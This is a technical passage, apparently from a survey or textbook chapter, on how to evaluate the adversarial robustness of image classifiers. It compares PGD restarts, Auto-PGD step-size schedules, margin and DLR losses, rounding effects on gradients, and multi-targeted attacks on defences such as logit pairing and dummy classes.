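Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that local maxima cause little trouble in practice. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each example formed a tight cluster without extreme outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks.

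The runs had found more than one maximum. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball are on average, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of nearly equal height. In the three-class example, by contrast, about 22 per cent of runs would end at a loss of 0.55 and 78 per cent at 1.32.

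Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses gradients of the loss but no information about its curvature, would find significantly better maxima than PGD. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack. They compared the idea to cryptography, which usually aims for security against adversaries with limited computing time rather than against all conceivable adversaries.

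They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. The experiment cannot rule out such maxima. If the starting points that lead to one fill 0.003 per cent of the ball, 100,000 random starts will all fall outside that region about one time in twenty. A region can easily be that small in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and requiring each of just 15 of them to start in a particular half of its range leaves only 0.003 per cent of the ball.

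Their own MNIST results show that restarts matter even when the losses cluster. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained network at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

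The strongest attack made the network misclassify a further 9.5 per cent of the test images. FGSM caused about a third as many new errors, and a single 100-step run about three quarters as many. Every increase in steps or restarts in the table found more adversarial examples, so even the strongest attack may have missed some.

Two things can reconcile this with the tight clusters. Some images lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly higher loss is enough to change the prediction. Also, with ten classes, the network can misclassify an image at one maximum but not at another with the same loss.

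### How much restarts can change a result

A public leaderboard listed this MNIST network's accuracy as 89.62 per cent under an attack with 100 steps and 50 restarts. Gowal and colleagues tuned the attack and lowered accuracy to 89.03 per cent with the same number of steps and restarts. They lowered it to 88.21 per cent with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, which took 360 times as much computation. More than half of the total drop required this extra computation, and none of the runs could show that the search was complete.

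The network's first layer may explain why restarts are so useful on it. Mądry and colleagues found that this layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter passes on a pixel's value only when the value is on one side of a threshold. Where all three filters output zero, the gradient for that pixel is also zero, so the signed step leaves the pixel where the random start put it. Each restart can therefore move a different set of pixels.

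Restarts are less effective on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues found that extra restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped lowering accuracy on four adversarially trained networks. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, 180 runs of 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 44.51 per cent. Targeting each of the nine other classes separately, with the same total number of gradient evaluations, reduced it to 44.05 per cent. Gowal and colleagues suggest that some images have adversarial examples that a random start seldom leads to, as in a more extreme version of the three-class example.

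The largest effects appeared on networks trained with logit pairing. These defences, from 2018, add a penalty on the logits to the training loss. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unperturbed images, adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and its perturbed version, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked such networks on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3, first with the usual PGD settings and then with more steps, larger steps and many restarts.

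| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of about 0.2 | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

An evaluation with the usual settings would have overstated the robust accuracy of the logit-squeezing network by at least 65 percentage points. For some images, 10,000 restarts on a network trained with clean logit pairing gave widely varying losses, and only a few starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error. Plots of the loss surface around the images showed many local maxima.

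These results are strong evidence against relying on PGD with default settings, but weaker evidence against the universal-attack claim as originally stated, because the attack that broke these networks was also PGD, with other settings. The results do refute the idea that the final losses always cluster. The clusters in the 2017 experiments came from networks trained normally or on PGD examples, and other training methods can produce a very different loss surface.

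The claim was about adversarially trained networks like the one in the last row, and that network's accuracy fell too. A single default run overstated its robust accuracy by at least 7.2 points.

On CIFAR-10, at twice the usual perturbation budget, step size and the number of steps mattered more than restarts. When Mosbach and colleagues went from 10 steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255, the logit-squeezing network's accuracy fell from 27.0 to 7.0 per cent. Using 100 restarts lowered it by a smaller amount, to 1.7 per cent. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes a similar case, in which adversarial logit pairing made the loss surface bumpier and PGD needed more steps but still succeeded.

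Too few steps can also make an ordinary training choice look like a defence. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained without regularisation and one with excessive weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Under five-step ℓ2 PGD, the unregularised network kept 0.12 per cent accuracy and the weight-decay network kept 7.11 per cent. With 100 steps, the weight-decay network's accuracy also fell below 0.1 per cent.

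A comparison between networks can be more reliable than their individual accuracies. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image networks that use two forms of attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the input against each other. Three random restarts raised the attack's success rate, but the relative vulnerability of the two designs stayed the same. This is not guaranteed, since the gap between networks in the logit-pairing results changed from 25 points to 83.

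*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tests 42 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, with attacks that use five restarts and 10, 200 or 500 steps. It ranks the encoders by how far their robustness falls when the attack gets longer. The rankings for 10 to 200 steps and 10 to 500 steps were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. Results for individual images were less predictable. In a subset of five encoders, some images that survived 200 steps failed at 500, and the failure rate differed distinctly for images that the shorter attack had left close to the boundary.

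### Starting points that change the output

Uniform random starts vary much more in their pixels than in the network's outputs, because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that uniform starts around an image produced logits only 0.38 apart on average.

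Suppose the image in the three-class example is made up of 100 copies of the two pixels, 200 pixels in all, and each gap changes by the average over the copies. The trap and the worst-case corners have the same losses as before. To escape the trap, a start must still have a difference of more than 0.23 between the first and second pixels, in either direction, but now averaged over all the copies. This average difference is typically only about 0.08, so a random start escapes about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent with two pixels.

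Tashiro and colleagues therefore choose starting points by their effect on the output. For each restart, their method draws a random vector w with one entry per class, each between −1 and 1, and takes two signed steps that increase w · z, where z is the vector of logits:

δ ← project(δ + η · sign(∇(w · z))).

The ordinary attack then starts from the resulting point. Each vector w raises the scores of some classes and lowers those of others, so different restarts begin by moving towards different incorrect classes. The two extra steps take about as much computation as two PGD steps.

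In the 200-pixel version of the example, if the true class's logit stays fixed, three quarters of all vectors w push the two groups of pixels in opposite directions. Steps of 0.2 are enough to get past the threshold of 0.23, so about 75 per cent of these starts escape, however many pixels the image has.

On the real network, the method increased the average distance between the starting logits from 0.38 to 6.41. After two ordinary PGD steps, the distance was only 0.43, because PGD raises the same loss from every starting point. The table compares attacks on three adversarially trained networks, with 20 restarts and the same number of gradients for each attack.

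| Dataset | Accuracy, uniform starts | Accuracy, output-diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The gain on MNIST was tiny. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network is less nonlinear, so varied inputs already produce varied outputs. Gowal and colleagues, however, found this network less linear around the test images than the CIFAR-10 networks. Another possible explanation is the thresholds in its first layer, because the diversifying steps also leave a pixel unchanged when its gradient is zero.

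With more steps and restarts, the method lowered accuracy to 88.13 per cent on MNIST and 44.00 per cent on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result took 150 steps and 20 restarts, about a sixtieth of the computation that Gowal and colleagues used to reach 44.03 per cent. Better starting points can therefore replace many restarts.

Lee and Chandrakasan use curvature to choose starting points instead. Their method estimates the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, which takes two extra gradients, and starts PGD from a point along that direction. On the network with excessive weight decay, this found more adversarial examples than random starts did with the same total number of gradients.

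### Why a fixed step size stalls

PGD with a fixed step size can keep jumping back and forth over a peak, as it did on the earlier one-pixel loss δ − δ². Halving the step at that point would have taken it straight to the peak.

Short steps from the beginning move each pixel slowly, so the attack tends to climb whichever peak is nearest to its starting point. A pixel at one limit needs 2ε/α steps to reach the other, which is 20 steps when α is ε/10 and 200 when it is ε/100.

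Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD at seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss soon levelled off below the best value they could reach. It kept rising for longer only when the steps were extremely short, and even then it ended no higher. Beyond a certain point, the number of steps is therefore a poor measure of the strength of an attack with a fixed step size.

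A flat loss curve does not show that the attack has found the worst case. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The curves levelled off within 20 steps and looked similar on adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. In the three-class example, the curve stays flat once the attack reaches the trap.

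The best step size also varies greatly between networks. The table gives accuracy on five of the networks that Croce and Hein attacked with 100 steps and five restarts, using cross-entropy. Three of the networks come from other defences: one that perturbs a whole batch of training images together by scattering their features, one that separates the classes in the network's hidden layers, and one that trains several networks to make different mistakes. The last column gives results for Auto-PGD, the method Croce and Hein proposed.

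| Network | Steps of ε/10 | Steps of ε/4 | Steps of 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Separated classes, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Diverse ensemble, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% |

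Steps of 2ε, long enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range, were the best fixed choice on two of these networks and the worst on the other three. Using ε/10 throughout would have overstated the accuracy of the feature-scattering network by at least 10 points. Gowal and colleagues reported that fixed signed steps of around ε/10, a common choice, were suboptimal on every dataset and network they had tested in a year. They preferred Adam, an optimiser that scales each entry of the step using past gradients, with a step size that falls tenfold after half of the steps and again after three quarters.

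### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD replaces the fixed step size with one that adapts to the attack's progress. The user chooses only the number of steps, N. The attack starts with long steps to explore the ball, then gradually shortens them to refine the best point found so far.

The first step size is α = 2ε. After an ordinary first step, each update combines a new signed step with part of the previous movement:

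u = project(δₖ + α · sign(g)),

δₖ₊₁ = project(δₖ + 0.75(u − δₖ) + 0.25(δₖ − δₖ₋₁)).

Despite its name, the "momentum" setting of 0.75 is the weight on the new step, and the previous movement has a weight of only 0.25. Including the previous movement steadies the search while the steps are long.

The attack decides whether to shorten its steps at fixed checkpoints. As fractions of N, these are p₁ = 0.22 and then

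pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06), with p₀ = 0.

With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals shrink, so the attack explores for a long time at first and can shorten its steps more often towards the end. At each checkpoint it halves α if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
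2. The attack did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The first condition detects steps that keep jumping over peaks. By the first checkpoint of a 100-step run, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised the loss for α to stay at 2ε. The second detects runs that pass the first test without raising the loss overall, such as a cycle in which the loss rises three times and then falls back to where it began.

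Each time it halves the step size, the attack goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Long steps into poor regions therefore do little harm. At the end, the attack outputs the best point it has found, not the last one.

The schedule scales with the number of steps, N, so a longer run explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first than a shorter run's but ends higher, whereas the loss in ordinary PGD stays on a plateau during the extra steps.

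Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. This is a demanding test, because an evaluator would have to run all six to know which was best. On average, though, the most reliable fixed setting, steps of ε/4 with momentum, left accuracy only 0.84 points higher than Auto-PGD did.

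Auto-PGD lost mainly on networks where a fixed step of 2ε worked best, such as the feature-scattering network in the table. Croce and Hein think these defences distort the loss surface so much that long jumps loosely guided by the gradient work better than climbing, but Auto-PGD shortens its steps as the run goes on. They therefore combined Auto-PGD with different kinds of attack in AutoAttack.

Adjusting the step size cannot make up for a bad starting point. In the three-class example, Auto-PGD's first step from the clean input lands on (1, 1), where every further step points out of the ball. Halving the step size and returning to the best point found so far change nothing, because that point is (1, 1).

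Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, questioned whether a fixed number of steps can suit every image. They ran Auto-PGD for 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the step at which it found its best point. That step varied widely between images, and for most it came after the 100 steps that AutoAttack allows. They concluded that the default limit stops the attack too early.

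The recording overstates the problem. In a 500-step run, the attack cannot shorten its steps until the first checkpoint, after step 110, by which point a 100-step run would be over. Late best points are therefore partly a result of the schedule, and the improvements found with very short steps may be small.

As an alternative, Liang and colleagues adapted a general-purpose solver that chooses each step's length by a line search, testing several distances along a direction before moving. The solver also estimates how close it is to a stationary point, so a user can tell which runs need more time. Its results were comparable to AutoAttack's. A poor local maximum can still pass its stopping test, a weakness it shares with the measure c(δ).

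### Newer search methods

*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) studies a search that needs no projection. At each step, the Frank-Wolfe method finds the point in the ball that would be worst if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it. In the ℓ∞ ball this gives

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γε · sign(g),

where γ is between 0 and 1. The result is an average of two points in the ball, so it cannot leave the ball. Unlike a PGD step, the move is longer for pixels that are far from the limit to which the gradient points. The basic version lowered accuracy more than PGD on all three types of network and both datasets in the study, and also more than two refined versions of itself. The study attributes the weakness of the refined versions to very sparse perturbations, which change few pixels. It did not include Auto-PGD, so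 it leaves open whether the method improves on an attack with a well-chosen step size.

Other methods aim to provide the benefits of restarts within a single run. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) builds on an attack that combines the current gradient with the previous search direction and steps along the sign of the result. These steps vary the network's output more than PGD steps do, so the attack can try different rival classes without restarting. WITCHcraft, a variant of PGD listed in the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), draws step sizes at random, which substantially raised PGD's success rate.

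Auto-PGD uses one step size for the whole image, while the attack by Tao and colleagues scales each pixel's step using past gradients. They show that ordinary signed PGD is also a gradient method with a separate step size for each pixel, but that this step size depends only on the current gradient. They tested their attack mainly on how well it transfers to other networks, so it is unclear how close it comes to the maximum loss on the network whose gradients it uses.

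Auto-PGD is still used for training as well as testing. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a study of a recent method for updating a network's weights, uses it to perturb the training images. For the ℓ1 ball, the paper's version of the attack changes only the k pixel values with the largest absolute gradients, then projects the result back onto the ball. The best step for a linear loss would change a single value, but changing k values at once lets the attack alter many pixels in a reasonable number of steps.

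Attacks have so many variants and settings that comparisons between them are hard to trust. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares attacks using AttackBench, which runs each one on the same networks with the same limit on forward and backward passes. AttackBench then scores how close each attack's perturbations come in size to the smallest adversarial ones that any tested attack found. An attack can score high and still miss the smallest perturbation that exists, because all the tested attacks may have missed it.

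## The loss the attack maximises

With three or more classes, the point of highest cross-entropy in the ball can be classified correctly even when the ball contains an adversarial example. This is because raising the scores of several wrong classes part of the way towards the true class's score can increase the loss more than raising one of them above it.

### A maximum in the wrong place

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two pixels and a linear classifier. The perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) must stay in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε = 0.8. The true class has a logit of 1 − δ₂, and the other classes, A and B, have logits of −δ₁ and δ₁.

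| Perturbation | Logits (true, A, B) | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | correct |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | correct |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | B |

The perturbation (0, 0.8) has the highest cross-entropy in the ball, but the network still answers correctly there. It is the only local maximum in the ball, so restarts don't help. With small steps, every run that converges ends at this point. A run can succeed only by stopping earlier at a misclassified point, and such points fill about 5 per cent of the ball.

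*MMA Training* offers a way to see how large the mismatch can get. *MMA Training* (2018) relates cross-entropy to a "soft" margin, which can be written as

S = log Σ exp(zᵢ) − z_y, with the sum running over the rival classes.

Cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(S)), where S is the log-sum-exp of the rival classes' logit leads over the true class, so maximising one maximises the other. With K classes, S exceeds the top rival's lead by at most log(K − 1). At the point of highest cross-entropy, the top rival's lead is therefore within log(K − 1) of the largest lead possible in the ball. This bound is about 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

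The allowance matters less when the logits are large. Doubling all three logits in the example changes no prediction, but it moves the points of highest cross-entropy to about (0.48, 0.64) and its mirror image (−0.48, 0.64), where the network is wrong. But large logits cause a different problem.

### Gradients that vanish on confident networks

Differentiating the cross-entropy formula with respect to the input gives

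∇L = Σ pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z_y), summed over the rival classes,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Each rival's lead contributes in proportion to that rival's probability. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1.

In exact arithmetic, a small gradient would not affect a signed step, which ignores the gradient's size, but computers round. Suppose one other class trails the true class by a logit gap of 17 and the rest are far behind. The true class then has probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁷), where e⁻¹⁷ is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The denominator is closer to 1 than to the next 32-bit number, 1 + 2⁻²³ (about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷), so it rounds to exactly 1. The computed probability is therefore 1 and the computed loss is 0. The same happens at a gap of about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

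Croce and Hein write the gradient in two parts, as software usually computes it:

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ.

At a gap of 17 the first part rounds to zero. The second part stays nonzero at larger gaps, because 32-bit numbers can be far smaller than 10⁻⁸, but it can have the wrong sign on its own. If raising a pixel increases the rival's logit at a rate of 0.3 and the true class's logit at a rate of 0.5, the attack should lower the pixel. Without the first part, only the 0.3 remains, and the attack raises the pixel. At gaps of roughly 90 to 100 the second part also rounds to zero, and a signed step leaves every pixel unchanged.

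Croce and Hein showed this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031. Dividing every logit by the same constant changes no prediction, so all four versions have the same true robust accuracy. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone sharply lowered the robust accuracy measured with PGD.

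Lee and Chandrakasan found the same problem in networks trained in the ordinary way, with no defence, where large weights inflate the logits. The loss was below 10⁻⁸ for many of the images on which FGSM failed. They tried dividing the logits by a constant. They also tried a targeted attack towards the second most likely class, which gives a large loss when the network is confident. The targeted attack generally worked better. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255 before and after they applied it to the images on which the ordinary attack had failed.

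| Network | FGSM | FGSM, then targeted | PGD | PGD, then targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 21.90% | 11.34% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Wide residual network, SVHN (house numbers) | 49.74% | 45.46% | 4.06% | 3.73% |
| Wide residual network, TinyImageNet | 19.78% | 3.36% | 2.02% | 0.40% |

The ordinary PGD attack had as many random starts as the combined attack had attempts, so the comparison is fair for PGD. But FGSM got a second attempt, which accounts for some of its improvement. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, reduced the problem, cutting FGSM's gain from 8.71 points to 4.48 on another small CIFAR-10 network.

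### Choosing the scale

Dividing the logits by too large a constant brings back the first problem. All classes then have nearly equal probabilities, so the attack pushes every rival up by about the same amount, even though most have little chance of overtaking the true class.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, look for the scale that minimises rounding error. They build on an earlier loss called MIFPE, which computes cross-entropy on rescaled logits:

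L(t·z/Δ, y), where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits.

The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After rescaling, the top two logits differ by t, whatever their original values. MIFPE sets t = 1, a value chosen by experiment.

The analysis compares the largest possible rounding error with the size of the gradient component that raises the second-highest logit relative to the highest. While the prediction is still correct, that component is proportional to t(1 − p_y). With two classes, t(1 − p_y) equals t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28, and t = 1 gives 97 per cent of the peak. With nine equally strong rivals, the peak moves to t ≈ 2.1. Yu and colleagues' new version uses the optimal t, and they report that it outperforms MIFPE and the other common losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

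They regard rounding error as a fundamental reason why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. It cannot be the only reason, since the two-pixel example involves no rounding.

### Margin and ratio losses

A more direct remedy is to maximise a loss that is positive only when the network is wrong. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, from 2016, is the highest rival logit minus the true class's logit, which is the negative of the margin. If the ball contains an adversarial example, the maximum of this loss over the ball is positive. The gradient of the loss is ∇(zⱼ − z_y), where j is the top rival, and it has no probability factor that could shrink it to zero.

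The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. This scale normally doesn't affect a signed step, but a defence that made its logits extremely small could in principle make the gradient too small for the computer to represent. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin loss by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, to get the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss.

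| Loss | Formula | Add a constant to all logits | Multiply all logits by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)) | no change | changes |
| Margin | max zᵢ − z_y | no change | multiplied by the same constant |
| DLR | (max zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | no change | no change |

In every formula, i runs over the rival classes. The earlier photograph with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "ship" has a DLR loss of −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 does not change this value. The perturbation that changes the logits to 3, 4 and 0 raises the DLR loss to 1/4 = 0.25.

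For a correctly classified input, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. Because of its denominator, the loss is higher at points where the top rival's logit is close to the true class's and the third-highest logit is well below both. This counteracts cross-entropy's tendency to raise several rival logits at once.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on the 43 networks they had used to test Auto-PGD. The fixed-step column shows results for PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, the version that most often did best.

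| Loss | Fixed-step PGD, average robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either alternative lowered average accuracy by more than 4 points, whereas switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. On these networks, the choice of loss therefore mattered more than the step-size schedule. The margin and DLR losses gave similar averages, but on individual networks the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. For attacks in the ℓ2 ball, the three losses differed only marginally.

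*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds that the margin loss is the most reliable on average but does worse than cross-entropy in some cases. The paper's attack switches losses partway through a run. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39.

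### One rival at a time

The margin loss uses whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, which may not be the class whose logit can be made to exceed that of the true class y. A multi-targeted attack avoids this problem, as in the earlier three-class example, by maximising z_t − z_y in a separate run for each wrong class t.

The DLR loss needs a different denominator for this purpose. If the network is right and the target is the third-ranked class, z_t − z_y divided by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ is always −1, so the loss gives the attack no direction. Croce and Hein's targeted version is

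(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

It requires at least four classes. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on this loss against nine target classes.

On ImageNet, attacking all 999 incorrect classes would take too much computation, so Gowal and colleagues targeted only those with the highest logits. Even with two targets, the attack beat ordinary PGD with the same number of gradients on three adversarially trained networks. One of these networks, which had layers designed to remove noise, looked more robust than a standard one of the three under ordinary PGD, but the two were level under the multi-targeted attack.

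The multi-targeted attack was not always stronger than ordinary PGD. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network it left 88.43 per cent accuracy, while PGD left 88.21 per cent with the same number of gradient evaluations. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, which made many random starts more useful than a separate loss for each rival class.

Robey and colleagues give a stronger theoretical argument for attacking each rival class separately. They prove that, for any classifier, maximising each rival's lead over the true class determines whether the ball contains an adversarial example. The proof assumes that the attacker finds each maximum exactly, which gradient steps cannot guarantee on a deep network that is nonlinear within the ball.

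Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA, runs 30 steps towards each rival class from one starting point. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard, robust accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times faster. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, also with 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. Their similar results suggest that attacking each rival class separately matters more than which of these two losses the attack uses.

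### Rivals that take turns

A targeted attack has to raise its chosen class above every other class, but the targeted margin loss compares that class with only the highest-scoring of the others. In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) traced many failed attacks to this limitation. In one CIFAR-10 example, the attack was aiming for class 7, but whenever it lowered the score of class 8, class 9 scored highest, and lowering class 9 put class 8 back on top. On one adversarially trained network, 226 of 512 images had some budget at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times.

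Their minimal-difference loss counts every class that is ahead of the target:

Σ max(0, zᵢ + κ − z_t), where κ is a tiny constant (10⁻¹⁵).

The attack minimises this sum. If the target has a logit of 2 and two other classes have logits of 2.3 and 2.2, the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and both classes affect the step. A class whose logit is already below the target's adds nothing to the loss, so it does not affect the step.

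Auto-PGD found on average 0.5 to 12.3 per cent more adversarial examples with this loss than with other losses, depending on the dataset and network. These figures are for targeted attacks and do not translate directly into lower robust accuracy, because an untargeted attack only has to make some other class score higher than the true class.

Lin and colleagues then changed the search as well, letting the perturbation leave the ball temporarily, with a growing penalty, instead of projecting after every step. This full method found a further 0.3 to 1.3 per cent more adversarial examples in less time, and an untargeted version beat the best earlier attack on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 to 2 per cent. They tuned some of its settings separately for each defence.

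### Defences that add dummy classes

The margin loss matches misclassification only if every class other than y counts as wrong. The DUCAT defence breaks this assumption by giving a K-class network 2K outputs, so that each real class y has a dummy class y + K. The network learns to assign clean images to the real class and perturbed images to the matching dummy class. The defence then converts any dummy prediction to its real class, so y and y + K both count as correct for an image of class y.

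An ordinary attack tries to push the input out of class y, and the easiest way out usually leads to the dummy partner. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4, its dummy 1 and the best other class 2. An attack that changes these to 2, 5 and 2.5 has raised the margin loss from −2 to 3, but the defence still gives the right answer. A successful attack has to raise some other class above both:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max zᵢ < 0, where i runs over all the remaining outputs.

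Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed a loss for this condition. It adds together two cross-entropy losses, one against the true class and one against its dummy, both computed on rescaled logits as in MIFPE. The loss against the true class has the weight

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K})))

and the other has weight 1 − α, so the attack concentrates on whichever of the two safe classes is ahead. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for networks that combine dummy classes with PGD training and with two other forms of adversarial training.

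| Training with dummy classes | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 62.71% | 73.03% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 57.81% | 58.23% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 63.80% | 74.90% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

AutoAttack overstated the first network's robust accuracy by at least 29 points. DAWA beat AutoAttack's result on that network within three steps, while AutoAttack takes about 4,900, so more computation would not have been a sensible fix. The margin loss is usually better than cross-entropy, but it did worst on all three networks because it compares the true class with only the highest-scoring other class, which here is often the dummy class.

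An evaluator could also match the attacker's goal to the defence's rule by merging each real class with its dummy, taking the higher of the two logits, and then running a standard attack on the merged outputs. But taking the higher logit switches abruptly between the two classes, which is probably not ideal. When Yu and colleagues made c so large that α was always close to 0 or 1, their attack was weaker than with c at about 2.

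### One loss for attacker and trainer

Robey and colleagues argue that the mismatch also undermines adversarial training, in which the attacker maximises and the trainer minimises the same cross-entropy. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0, cross-entropy divided by log 2 is never below the error. Minimising this upper bound makes sense for the trainer, because a low bound keeps the error low, but maximising it makes less sense for the attacker, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero. They propose that the attacker should instead maximise the amount by which wrong classes outscore the correct one, while the trainer keeps cross-entropy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument.

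They tested the proposal by training on BETA's perturbations, a method they call BETA-AT. They were particularly interested in robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first learning-rate cut and then declines. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for the best and last checkpoints.

| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
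|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA-AT almost eliminated the decline. If the trainer keeps the best checkpoint, BETA-AT's advantage over PGD training shrinks to 0.7 points with the same number of steps. It also targets nine rival classes for each image, so ten steps take 90 gradients instead of 10.

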